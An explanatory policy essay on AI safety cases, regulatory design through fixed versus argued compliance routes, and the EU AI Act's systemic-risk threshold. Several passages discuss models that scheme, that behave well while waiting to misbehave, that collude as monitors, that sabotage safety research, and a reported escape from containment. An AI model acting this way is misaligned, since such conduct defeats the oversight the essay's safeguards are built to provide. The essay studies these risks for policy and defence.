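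Even the safety case for the first model depends on the company keeping that model's weights secure. If someone discovers much better scaffolding, the company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights it has let anyone download.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticizes the published template for linking one claim directly to evidence, without an argument for why that evidence is enough. The claim is that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack.

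### When inability runs out

AISI accepts that confidence in this argument should fall as a model's scores approach the danger threshold. Near the threshold, small errors matter, whether in the exercises, the threshold itself or the assumption that the model did its best. Clymer and colleagues rate tests of dangerous abilities as potentially strong evidence but poorly suited to very capable systems. A model that could do half of a large economy's mental work would probably have some of the abilities on any list of dangerous ones.

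When Clymer answered the survey, it was already becoming hard to argue that AI models couldn't help people make chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic had both said that their best models were close to giving meaningful help. Clymer thought the companies could still provide high assurance by making a control argument instead. Anthropic's safeguards had withstood thousands of hours of attacks by fairly skilled contractors, and the company could watch black markets for anyone selling a way to bypass them.

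A company making a control argument assumes that some users and some copies of its model are trying as hard as they can to cause a catastrophe, and assesses whether its safeguards would stop them. This pessimism is attractive, but if the company's models produce more work than people can check, it will use other models as monitors, and those might collude with the models they watch.

A developer whose safety case relies on a model's trustworthiness has to account for rare failures. Suppose a model misbehaves dangerously in one conversation out of a million. A test of 10,000 conversations has a 99 percent chance of missing this, but it would happen about ten times a day in a service that handles ten million conversations daily. A model that behaves well only because it is waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave is even harder to catch, because more tests of the same kind won't expose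 it. Wasil and colleagues suggest a way to evaluate tools for detecting such models. Testers prepare perhaps 100 models that behave identically on chosen inputs, some of them secretly trained to deceive, and the developer has to identify the deceptive ones by examining only their internal workings. A developer who could do this reliably would have much better evidence of a model's trustworthiness than good behaviour alone.

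Deference arguments could in principle extend to systems far more capable than people. Clymer imagines researchers starting with a model they have good reason to trust. That model helps build and vouch for a more capable one, and so on up to superintelligence. He thinks developers could become more than 90 percent confident that the final system is safe, and acknowledges that many people disagree. Even if he is right, the chance of failure could still be close to one in ten, which is about what ten handovers would give if each were 99 percent reliable. Wasil and colleagues suggest a limit of 1 in 100,000 for loss of control.

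### Can companies produce such cases in time?

Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a group that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted. If AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work arrived within four years, he puts the chance that companies could make high-assurance safety cases for it below 20 percent. By high assurance he means something like a total risk of existential catastrophe below 0.25 percent over a company's lifetime.

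According to the survey, Greenblatt sees two main obstacles. A company would need security good enough to stop the most capable states from stealing its models. It would also have to rule out *scheming*, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. Greenblatt can imagine favourable evidence lowering the probability of scheming to about 3 percent, though he sees only a 15 percent chance of getting evidence that good. Getting from 3 percent to 0.25 percent would take another argument that cut the risk twelvefold. He thinks there is perhaps a 40 percent chance that control measures couldn't achieve even a tenfold cut without making the company uncompetitive.

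Greenblatt doesn't expect companies to stop when they fail to make a safety case. A pause might last years, and a company that paused might lose its place at the frontier. He thinks a relatively responsible company often shouldn't pause, because it could use its own models to reduce the danger from less careful rivals.

Clymer agrees with much of this. He doesn't expect high assurance against extinction-level threats from vastly superhuman AI for at least five years, partly because developers can't learn by trial and error from systems capable of taking over. But he disagrees about how much progress is possible below that standard. Other defenders of safety cases reply that alignment research is meant to close this gap, and that people should be alarmed if companies can't offer for AI what engineers routinely offer for a single aircraft. They don't consider it a flaw in the requirement that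 developers can't yet meet it.

The reply is persuasive only if the requirement is binding. Greenblatt is predicting what companies will do voluntarily, under pressure from competitors who don't wait. A law that applied to all of them would remove much of that pressure, though not the pressure from developers abroad. He thinks governments are unlikely to act that forcefully in time, so readers who are more optimistic about regulation have less reason to accept his conclusion.

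### Does arguing for safety distort the evidence?

*Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (Greenblatt, 2025) also argues that writing a safety case puts researchers in the mindset of explaining why a model is safe, when they should be looking for signs that it isn't. The company wants to look good, and will probably go ahead even if the argument is weak. Greenblatt would prefer that the company publish a risk report with the strongest evidence for and against the model's safety.

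Greenblatt himself sets out the best counterargument. When evidence is scarce and companies control most of it, saying that a company can't show its model is safe suggests that it should stop, whereas saying that there is no compelling evidence of danger suggests that it may continue. Greenblatt agrees that developers should carry the burden of proof, but he expects them to respond with bad safety cases and doubts that critics who point this out will provoke strong action.

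*Clear, Compelling Arguments* answers that safety engineers know this failure well and call it "paper safety", meaning documents that confirm what a company has already decided. A proper safety case, in York's view, gathers evidence of risk throughout development, so Greenblatt's criticism applies to the shortened version that AI researchers have adopted. This answers only half of the criticism, because starting earlier gives engineers more chances to discover a problem but doesn't change what their employer wants the document to conclude. The safety case for the British military's Nimrod aircraft, for example, missed serious dangers before one crashed in 2006. An independent reviewer with the power to reject a safety case does change the incentive, since a company then loses time by submitting a weak one.

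### Is AI like an oil platform?

Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, doubts that other industries are a good example to follow. Safety engineers mostly deal with complicated machines whose many parts they understand and can test, whereas an AI system may have a simple structure around one component that nobody understands. The risks are also adversarial, because they come from people, and perhaps models, trying to get past the safeguards. Engineers can measure how often a valve fails, but a failure rate measured among ordinary users is a poor guide to how often a model's safeguards will fail, because someone who finds a prompt that defeats them can use it every time and share it with others. Shlegeris thinks guarding against dishonest employees is a closer comparison.

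York's engineers concede part of the point in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, which notes that safety and security have historically been separate fields and that attempts to write security cases have met practical difficulties. A developer therefore can't borrow an oil company's methods and expect the same assurance. But the argument for putting the burden of proof on developers depends on who creates the risk and who knows most about it, not on those methods, and AI companies closely resemble oil companies in both respects. Shlegeris doesn't reject safety cases altogether either. He co-wrote a published sketch of one based on control, which treats the model itself as a possible adversary.

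His other complaint, a political one, is that safety researchers concentrate too much on futures in which governments and companies will accept expensive precautions. Clymer, despite his work on safety cases, now thinks that near-term policy should focus on transparency, and he advises people in the United States to avoid the term "safety case" because it is associated with slow European regulation.

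### If no developer can make the case

A safety case covers a particular use of a model, so its failure needn't rule out every other use. A company that can't justify releasing a model's weights may be able to justify access through its own monitored service, or use by a small group of vetted customers. A regulator should consider these narrower uses before refusing outright. But narrower uses aren't always safer. If a company can't rule out that a model is scheming, using it only inside the company could be one of the more dangerous options, since the model might sabotage the research meant to make its successors safe.

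If no scope is acceptable, the regulator might lower its standard. Greenblatt thinks a case for a 5 percent risk is more achievable than one for 0.25 percent. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes a British principle that could have a similar effect. It requires operators to reduce risks until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. If this were the only test for an AI system that nobody knows how to make safe, it could excuse a very large risk, because no effective measure would be available at a reasonable price.

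A government might still accept such a risk, for instance because it feared that a hostile state was about to build the same system. Elected leaders should then make that decision openly and call it an exception. If a reviewer instead approves the model as "safe enough", every later developer can cite the approval as a precedent.

If a developer can't make an acceptable safety case, the regulator has to refuse approval. This rule has to apply to every developer, or it will mainly punish those who admit they can't make a case. It also has to cover models that people already use. Cullen barred new offshore platforms from starting without an accepted safety case, but he asked operators of existing platforms only to submit one as soon as practicable. A similar arrangement for AI would leave current models running while their developers wrote their safety cases, so the law would need to set a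 deadline.

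## The case for offering both routes with a strict default

A regulator that accepts only safety cases will find it hard to reject a weak one, because rejection leaves the developer with no lawful way to release its model. If the law also offers a fixed route, a developer whose case is rejected can still comply by adopting a known list of safeguards. The fixed requirements can also be stricter, because a developer with a better method can argue for it in a safety case.

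Economists and lawyers give another reason for offering a choice. A developer knows more about its own model than any official does, and the route it picks may reveal some of that knowledge.

### Menus of contracts

In 1986 the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole worked out how a government should deal with a monopoly whose costs it doesn't know. Their solution was to offer a menu of contracts and let the company choose, according to *Jean Tirole* (2014), a background paper by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences for Tirole's Nobel prize.

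Suppose a city wants a company to run its buses. An efficient company could do it for $80 million a year and an inefficient one for $120 million, but the city can't tell which kind a company is. It offers either a flat $100 million or full reimbursement of costs. The efficient company takes the flat payment and keeps $20 million. The inefficient one would lose $20 million on the flat payment, so it asks for reimbursement. Each company's choice reveals its costs. If the city offered only reimbursement, neither company would have a reason to economise. If it offered only a flat payment, it would have to pay $120 million to be sure of having buses, which would overpay an efficient company by $40 million.

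Laffont and Tirole's full menu has a contract for every level of cost. The company announces what it expects to spend, which determines a lump sum and the share of any overrun that the government will cover. The most efficient company covers all its own overruns. Efficient companies make extra profit, like the $20 million above, because they could pretend to be inefficient. The Academy cites a result by Rogerson that a menu of just two contracts captures at least three quarters of the social surplus from the full menu, under particular assumptions about companies' costs and managers' preferences.

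A safety regulator can't copy this scheme directly. Laffont and Tirole's government can see what the company spent, but accounts don't show a model's actual risk, and a dangerous model may run for a long time without an accident. Their government also pays the company, while AI regulators would mostly impose costs. Flat payments encourage companies to cut any aspect of quality that buyers can't see before they buy, which surely includes protection against unlikely catastrophes.

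The government must also keep its promises, because a company that expects officials to cut its payment as soon as its costs fall may not invest in lowering them. An AI regulator could create the same problem by making every good idea in a safety case compulsory the following year.

A menu of options sorts companies only if each kind does better with a different option, and this part of the theory does carry over to AI. The safety case route must therefore leave developers with strong evidence better off than the default would, and leave all other developers worse off.

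### Defaults that nobody would choose

Contract law has a related idea, the *penalty default*. When a contract leaves a gap, a court fills it with a default rule. A penalty default is a rule that at least one party dislikes, so that this party has a reason to speak up and write a different term. Boardman (2013), in *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*, credits the concept to Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner, and notes that scholars have argued ever since about which rules, if any, qualify.

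Ayres and Gertner's best-known example is an English rule from 1854. If a carrier delivers a machine part late and a mill stands idle, the carrier doesn't owe the mill's lost profits unless the owner warned the carrier of them beforehand. The owner knows what a delay would cost, and the rule gives the owner a reason to tell the carrier.

A default gets a party to disclose what it knows only if the default hurts that party, the party knows about the default, and disclosing hurts it less than staying silent. A strict default for frontier AI could meet all three conditions. But an AI developer gains by exaggerating how safe its model is, whereas the mill owner has little reason to exaggerate his possible loss, because the carrier would charge him more. A strict default will therefore get developers to disclose information, but someone still has to check it.

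### When a developer will argue

A simple cost model shows how the default affects a developer's choice. The numbers are invented, and all are in millions of dollars.

The fixed route costs the developer S, for example for extra safeguards. Preparing a safety case costs A. If the reviewer accepts the case, the developer pays nothing more. If the reviewer rejects it, the developer also has to pay S to follow the fixed route, and loses D because its model comes out late.

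Let p be the chance of acceptance. Arguing then costs A + (1 − p)(S + D) on average, which is less than S if p is greater than (A + D)/(S + D). With S = 100, A = 20 and D = 30, that threshold is 50/130, or about 0.38, so the developer will argue if it thinks the chance of acceptance is better than 38 percent.

Suppose the legislature doubles the cost of the fixed route to 200, hoping to make developers take safety more seriously. The break-even chance of approval falls to 50/230, or about 0.22. The harsher default encourages developers with weaker arguments to try the holistic route, because they have more to gain by avoiding the fixed one. Raising the cost of rejection has the opposite effect. If S stays at 100 and D rises to 100, a developer needs at least a 0.6 chance of approval.

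Whether this separates safe developers from unsafe ones depends on how often the reviewer makes mistakes. Suppose the reviewer accepts 80 percent of safety cases for safe models and 30 percent of those for unsafe ones, and developers know both rates.

| Cost of fixed route (S) | Cost of delay (D) | Chance needed to argue | Safe developer (0.8) | Unsafe developer (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 0.38 | argues | takes fixed route |
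| 200 | 30 | 0.22 | argues | argues |
| 100 | 100 | 0.60 | argues | takes fixed route |
| 200 | 60 | 0.31 | argues | takes fixed route |

With the harsher default and a short delay, safe and unsafe developers all submit safety cases. If there are ten developers of each kind, the reviewer accepts on average eight safe models and three unsafe ones, so more than a quarter of the accepted models are unsafe. Doubling the delay to 60 just about restores the separation between safe and unsafe developers. But no choice of S and D helps if the reviewer is as likely to accept an unsafe model as a safe one. If the reviewer accepts only half of the safe cases, the delay of 100 in the third row deters safe developers too.

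### Evidence from models of drug approval

Statisticians have studied the same problem in drug regulation. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, imagine a $10 million clinical trial that leads to approval for 80 percent of effective drugs and 5 percent of ineffective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective won't run the trial, because it would lose $5 million on average. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to gain $40 million and will run it. If ineffective drugs then outnumber effective ones by 20 to 1 in trials, 56 percent of approved drugs will be ineffective. The regulator can deter these companies by tightening the standard so that only one in 200 ineffective drugs would pass, because they would again lose money on average.

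An AI developer whose safety case is accepted can release its model without the fixed safeguards. If that is worth billions to the developer, the reviewer would have to accept almost no bad cases, and a 5 percent error rate could be far too high.

A stricter test may discourage companies from submitting good products, which *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) counts as an error, while an easier test attracts less effective products. In the paper's analysis, companies choose how large a trial to run, and a company that knows its product is worse than the existing ones does best with the smallest trial allowed, because a larger trial makes it less likely to pass by luck. An AI regulator could respond by setting a minimum amount of testing for every safety case.

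All these calculations assume that the applicant has a good idea of whether its product works, but an AI developer may not. If its model hides dangerous abilities or intentions, the developer may sincerely believe in its safety case and choose the argued route. The menu then sorts developers by their confidence, which is a poor proxy for the safety of their models.

When sorting works well, it also creates a danger, because the fixed route fills up with developers who couldn't make a good safety case. Its safeguards therefore have to be strong enough for the riskiest models, not just for typical ones. An office whose stairs are within 20 metres of every desk is reasonably safe even if its architect is bad at fire engineering. But nobody has a similarly dependable list of safeguards for a highly capable AI model.

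### A ban that an expert board can lift

In 2023 a researcher who writes as davidad proposed two compute thresholds for large training runs, in a post listed on the AI Alignment Forum's *Compute Governance* page. Above the lower threshold, government or international inspectors would watch the training, test the model for dangerous abilities along the way, and have the power to pause the run. Above the higher one, training would be illegal by default. A developer could still go ahead if its safety case convinced a supermajority of an international board of experts and the representatives of every participating country agreed.

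The count would include earlier computation that contributed to the model, such as training a base model or any model that generated training data, so a developer couldn't get under the threshold by dividing the work into stages.

A ban is the harshest default. If a training run is worth $2 billion to its developer, and A and D are still 20 and 30, the developer needs only a 2.5 percent chance of success to make arguing worthwhile. Almost every developer would try, so the ban would do little to sort them, and safety would depend on the experts and governments.

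Requiring so many people to agree is a sensible response because it makes a wrongful approval less likely, but it also makes a wrongful refusal more likely. If five countries decided independently and each approved a sound case 90 percent of the time, all five would approve it only 59 percent of the time. With ten countries, that falls to 35 percent. A single government could also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, for example to hold back another country's company.

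The proposal softens the ban by raising both thresholds slightly every day. A developer that can't persuade the board can wait, or train a smaller model in the meantime. This gives it a slow kind of fixed route, though the board could vote to lower the thresholds if researchers discovered more efficient algorithms. The daily increases also avoid the sudden jump in capabilities that might follow the end of a complete pause. But they depend on the assumption that a level of compute that is too dangerous today will be safe enough later, even if no one has learned how to control the resulting models.

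### A permit judged as a whole

In April 2024, the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* announced a more detailed plan, a bill that the Washington advocacy group had drafted as a starting point for Congress. *RTFB*, a section-by-section commentary, explains how the bill would have worked.

The bill sorted AI systems into tiers. A system trained with less than 10^24 operations would at first face no restrictions. Above that, the developer had to register its training plan and test the system every month. If the system scored 80 percent on any of several listed benchmarks, the developer had to stop training and report the result, and the system moved up to the "high-concern" tier.

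High-concern systems would need separate permits for the hardware, the training, the possession of the model's weights and the release. Three randomly chosen judges would score each application within 60 days, with help from private technical experts. They would consider, for example, the developer's explanation of why the planned capabilities were safe, its plan for shutting the system down, and evidence that the system would behave well under plausible conditions. They could also attach conditions or ask for revisions. Developers of specialised systems, such as weather forecasters and fraud detectors, could use a fast track with a form of less than two pages.

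This resembles a two-route regime but lacks an important part, a fixed route for powerful general-purpose models. The fast track is only for specialised products, so the developer of a general-purpose model has to persuade the judges, and has no list of safeguards to fall back on if it fails. *RTFB* objects that a company might spend heavily on a system without knowing what score would be enough, and asks for more clear rules and hard requirements. A fixed route open to these developers would answer that complaint.

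*RTFB* also gives a good reason for keeping some judgement. If officials can't consider whether a company is acting in bad faith, the rules have to be strict enough for companies that look for every loophole, which burdens careful companies too. If officials can consider it, they may favour insiders. With two routes, the strict rules can be open to everyone, and officials can use discretion only to decide whether to relax them. Favouritism would still be possible, but a newcomer the officials disliked could always comply by following the strict rules.

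One weakness of the fast track is that it admits systems based on their purpose, such as generating images, whereas *RTFB* argues that the decision should mostly depend on what a system can do. A fast track is safe only if a developer can't enter it by describing a general-purpose model as a specialised one.

A total score has one advantage over a checklist, though *RTFB* doubts that regulators should add up scores at all. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) prove that a regulator with only test results can keep out all non-compliant providers and retain all compliant ones only if every random mixture of failing models also fails. (Their theorem also has a technical condition about borderline cases.) Checklists often break this rule. Suppose a model must refuse at least 90 percent of dangerous requests about biology and 90 percent of those about hacking.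 One model refuses 100 percent of the biology requests and 84 percent of the hacking requests, and another does the reverse. Both fail, but a company that sends each request to one of them at random refuses 92 percent of each kind and passes without having improved either model.

Setting the requirement on the average of the two rates would close this loophole, because the mixture has the same average as each model. But excellent results in biology could then make up for poor ones in hacking. A regulator that judges applications as a whole should probably keep a few absolute minimums for the worst dangers, even though companies may find ways to game them.

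The Center for AI Policy's revised bill (2025) would exempt developers that spend less than $1 billion on training. The others would need independent auditors to certify their safeguards, and a new federal office would review the audits before issuing permits to release a model. This would spare the government some work, but private auditors would then make some of the errors. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models competing regulators of AI, finds that they need a reason to invest in good evaluations, because carelessness is more profitable when the government can't tell a careful regulator from a careless one. The federal office would therefore have to recheck a sample of the audits.

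### Does a choice favour rich companies?

A large company can spread the cost of a safety case over many customers. Suppose the fixed route costs a small company only 30, because it has a smaller model to protect, while A is still 20 and D is still 30. The small company then needs a chance of success of at least 50/60, or 0.83, for a safety case to be worthwhile. A larger competitor whose fixed route costs 100 needs a chance of only 0.38.

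Attitudes to risk can widen the gap. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) emphasises that applicants' risk preferences affect who applies. A start-up that one rejection would bankrupt may avoid the argued route even with a safe model and strong evidence, whereas a large company can absorb the loss.

The small company can still take the fixed route, so it is no worse off than under fixed rules alone, but it is at a disadvantage if larger rivals get their products out more cheaply. Regulators can narrow the gap by publishing the arguments they accept, without the trade secrets, so that others can reuse them. An argument that several companies have used successfully can become a new option on the fixed route. The regulator could also waive its fees for small firms, as the 2024 bill did for some applicants, though fees would be a small part of the cost. In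 any case, few companies above a spending threshold like the one in the 2025 bill would be unable to afford a safety case.

The more worrying possibility is that money makes bad arguments more persuasive. A rich company can hire former regulators, run dozens of tests and present the most flattering ones. In the cost model, this raises the unsafe developer's chance of acceptance from 0.3 to perhaps 0.5, and at the original costs the developer would then choose to argue. Publishing accepted arguments doesn't solve this, so the regulator has to require companies to report every test they ran, and be able to run some tests itself. The 2024 bill would have made this problem worse by counting reputation and resources in an applicant's favour.

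Appeals can also favour persistent developers. *RTFB* criticises the bill for giving companies several chances to win approval, even though approving a dangerous model is the worse mistake. If an unsafe developer has a 30 percent chance of convincing each of two independent panels, it has a 51 percent chance of convincing at least one. An appeal that corrected procedural errors without reassessing the evidence would reduce this risk.

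### Does the regulator have to do everything twice?

A regulator that offers both routes has to write fixed requirements and also employ people who can judge safety cases. As a rough illustration of the extra work, the invented costs from the comparison of rules and standards come to about $10.5 million for the rule alone and about $15.9 million for the standard alone, at 48 models a year.

If ten developers argue a safety case and 38 follow the rule, offering both routes costs about $14.5 million. That is more than the rule alone but less than reviewing everyone. If all 48 argue a safety case, the cost rises to almost $26 million, and the rule saves nothing. Offering both routes is affordable only if most developers follow the rule, and a very harsh default makes that unlikely.

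Too many applications also cause delays. Longer delays raise D, which discourages some weak applicants, but they also hold up safe developers. A legislature would do better to keep the fixed route tolerable and charge applicants the full cost of their reviews. Bank supervisors have long let some banks choose between standard formulas and their own risk models, so they have seen how many applicants such a choice attracts.

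Some of the extra work is also useful in itself. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a government could first require safety cases just to gather information, without any power to penalise developers or stop a release. Officials would learn how such arguments succeed and fail before anything depended on their verdicts. In the cost model, this means reducing the reviewer's error rates before raising the cost of the default. If a legislature raised that cost first, it would attract the most weak arguments when its reviewers were least able to recognise them.

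## How the EU AI Act lets providers argue against its compute threshold

The EU's AI Act lets a developer argue against a compute threshold by trying to show that its model isn't among the most capable, but the developer can't use good safeguards to escape the rules. Other parts of the Act come closer to offering two alternative routes to compliance.

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with *systemic risk*, which is the risk that the capabilities of the most advanced models could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. The rules apply to the model's *provider*, the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market.

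### From the threshold to the notice

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model enters this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also place a model in the class by deciding, using criteria in an annex to the Act, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 51 also contains the rebuttable presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act left Articles 51 and 52 unchanged.

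Suppose a company plans a chatbot model with 225 billion parameters and intends to train it on 20 trillion tokens. *The EU Is Asking for Feedback on Frontier AI Regulation* (2025), a summary of a consultation draft from the Commission, gives the formula for such models as six times the number of parameters times the number of training examples. That makes 2.7 × 10^25 operations. The company expects later stages of training to add 0.3 × 10^25, for a total of 3 × 10^25, or three times the threshold.

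The company first needs to know whether its model is general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. A chatbot clearly qualifies, but a model that can only transcribe speech doesn't, however much compute went into it. The guidelines don't bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

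*Article 52* then requires the company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the main training run starts, so for this company the two weeks begin with the estimate. A company that expected to use only 0.9 × 10^25 operations would have to keep monitoring its total and notify the Commission if it later expected to meet the threshold.

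The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the company reached it. According to *Recital 112*, part of the Act's explanatory text as copied by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, early notice helps officials see which models are coming and matters most for open-source models, because the rules may be harder to enforce once anyone can download the model.

### What the company can argue

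The company may send "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with its notice to show that, exceptionally, its model poses no systemic risk. Because the notice comes so early, the company will usually be arguing about a model it hasn't trained yet.

According to *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers*, a guide by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, a company can argue either that its model lacks high-impact capabilities or that the model has them but poses no systemic risk.

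The evidence for the first ground is mostly test scores. Suppose the company has trained two smaller versions of its model. One used 3 × 10^23 operations and scored 34 percent on a set of difficult tests, and the other used ten times as many and scored 46 percent. If the next tenfold increase also adds 12 points, the full model will score 58 percent, compared with 85 percent for the best models on the market. The Commission accepts such forecasts, but strongly advises providers to add any other information that bears on capability, including the model's size and design, its training data and methods, and the tools it is likely to use. A low score would be weak evidence if the company had tested the model without tools that its customers will have.

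These figures might persuade the Commission, but the company can't know in advance how large the gap has to be. It bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, so it will probably lose a close case. The Commission also looks at how far a model exceeds the threshold, so the presumption is harder to rebut at 3 × 10^25 operations than at 1.1 × 10^25. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), an article on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, calls the criteria "qualitative and discretionary" and says that the Commission keeps broad leeway to decide which models count as the most advanced.

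The group of leading models also changes as the technology improves. The Commission compares the new model with the leading ones at the time of the notice. If training takes six months, the leading models will probably be more capable by the time the company releases its own. The company would have a better argument then, but it can't wait because it must notify the Commission within two weeks.

### Why safeguards don't count

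Suppose instead that the company's forecast shows its model will match the best ones, but the company has an excellent filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. The Commission does not accept the filter as a reason to take the model out of the systemic-risk class. In its view, the model still poses risks that the company must keep assessing and reducing, and the filter is one way to reduce them.

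The company is arguing about whether the requirement applies to it at all, whereas an architect who offers an earlier fire alarm to justify a longer walk to the exit accepts that the fire code applies. The Commission is right not to let a filter exempt a model, because the company would then no longer have a duty to check that the filter still worked, even if users found a way around it a month later.

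But this leaves providers very little room to use the second ground. The Act defines systemic risk in terms of high-impact capabilities, and the Commission gives no example of a model that has those capabilities but poses no such risk. In practice, a provider is most likely to succeed by showing that its model is well behind the frontier.

### While the Commission decides

Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision, and submitting arguments doesn't suspend the provider's duties. If the training run lasts 90 days at a steady pace and uses nearly all of the planned compute, the total will pass 10^25 operations at about day 30. On the Commission's reading, the duties apply from then on. If the Commission accepts the arguments on day 60, the duties end that day, so even a successful provider will have been bound for about a month. A slow decision therefore costs the provider money,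 but a dangerous model stays regulated while the Commission decides.

Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the company a draft decision, hear its reply and let it see the file. It must also give reasons. A rejection confirms that the model is in the systemic-risk class, and the company remains subject to four main duties under Article 55, which The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) summarises:

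- It must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do something harmful.
- It must assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.
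- It must report serious incidents to the Commission.
- It must protect the model against theft and misuse.

These duties continue as long as the company develops and offers the model. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Its publication *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says its AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions, but the Commission can demand access to a model, order risk reductions, restrict or recall the model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover.

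If the Commission accepts a provider's arguments, the provider still has the duties that apply to every general-purpose model. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists these as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Open-source developers gain more from acceptance, because open-source models outside the systemic-risk class can also be exempt from some documentation duties.

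The Commission's acceptance of a company's argument lasts only while the facts behind it hold. If the finished model scores 80 percent instead of the forecast 58, the company must notify the Commission again, and the Commission can reverse its decision. The Commission can also designate the model later under a separate power, even if the company's evidence was sound.

### Who can ask again after six months

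Article 52 also lets some providers request reassessment after six months, but only for models that the Commission has designated on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A provider whose arguments against the compute threshold failed can't use this procedure.

Suppose a second company's model used only 0.8 × 10^25 operations but was so capable that the Commission designated it. Six months later, that company can request a reassessment if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission upholds the designation, the company can ask again after another six months. The company whose model used 3 × 10^25 operations has no such right, although a year later its model may be the weaker of the two and far behind the frontier.

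A provider whose argument the Commission has rejected could ask the EU's courts to annul the decision, but they would judge it on the facts at the time the Commission made it. The provider could also argue that its model no longer has high-impact capabilities, since the Commission says that the level of capability that counts as high-impact rises over time, but Article 52 contains no procedure for this. This gap is hard to justify, because a provider that honestly notified the Commission on the basis of a forecast should be able to return with the results of the finished model.

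### No public attempt so far

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of any provider using its right to argue against the threshold. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, but it does not seem to have done so. Providers send their notices through a confidential platform, described in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, so a provider may have made the argument without the public knowing.

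According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November 2026, the AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which models escaped containment. The report mentions no dispute over classification.

The silence is a little surprising, because a rejected argument doesn't delay a model, so in the cost model even a modest chance of success should make arguing worthwhile. The leading developers are probably silent partly because they would have to argue that their models aren't among the most advanced, after telling customers the opposite. They may also prefer not to hand over more evidence than they must. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an AI Office official complained in March 2026 that larger providers were hesitant to share information. Smaller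 developers a few steps behind have a better argument, but many of them can hope that the EU will raise the threshold instead.

### Pressure to raise the threshold

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold by July 2025 to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a rebuttal mechanism. Article 52 already contains one, so they presumably wanted something easier to use.

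The Commission can change the figure without a new vote on the whole Act. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with the technology. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose regular reviews in a report for the Commission's research centre, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update in April 2026, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. The figure was still 10^25 in the text of 27 July.

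An industry submission from 2025, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, asks for a threshold of 10^26 operations. The company with 3 × 10^25 operations would then have no presumption to rebut. The same might be true of some of the world's leading developers, since even some of Anthropic's frontier models stayed within 10^26. Such models could still belong in the systemic-risk class because of their capabilities, but the Commission would have to make the case against each one instead of relying on a presumption.

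The submission also asks for an optional capability test as an alternative to the compute test. The effect of having two routes depends largely on who chooses between them. If providers could choose freely, a developer with a small but very capable model would pick the compute test, and one with a large but weak model would pick the capability test. Both would escape the rules, even though the small, capable model should be covered. A safer version would let providers use capability tests only to rebut the presumption, which Article 52 already allows. The Commission has not published a score below which it will accept that argument.

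The submission also complains that a developer whose model is just below the threshold may avoid small safety improvements because the extra training would push the model over it. This complaint supports a higher threshold more directly, but raising the threshold would only move the problem to other models.

### The code of practice and its alternative

Once a model is in the systemic-risk class, the provider has a choice much more like the one in a building code. It can follow an approved code of practice or a European harmonised standard. Under Article 55, as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a provider that does neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The company's filter is relevant at this stage because the argument is now about whether its safeguards are good enough.

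The standard is the closest thing to a fixed route, because a provider that meets it is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. The code is looser, because it prescribes the process in some detail but lets each provider define its own risk tiers and argue that it has stayed within them. A provider that signs the code must write a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it manages risk, and send the AI Office a Model Report for each model. In the report, which is close to a safety case, the provider must justify why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and state when that justification would stop being valid.

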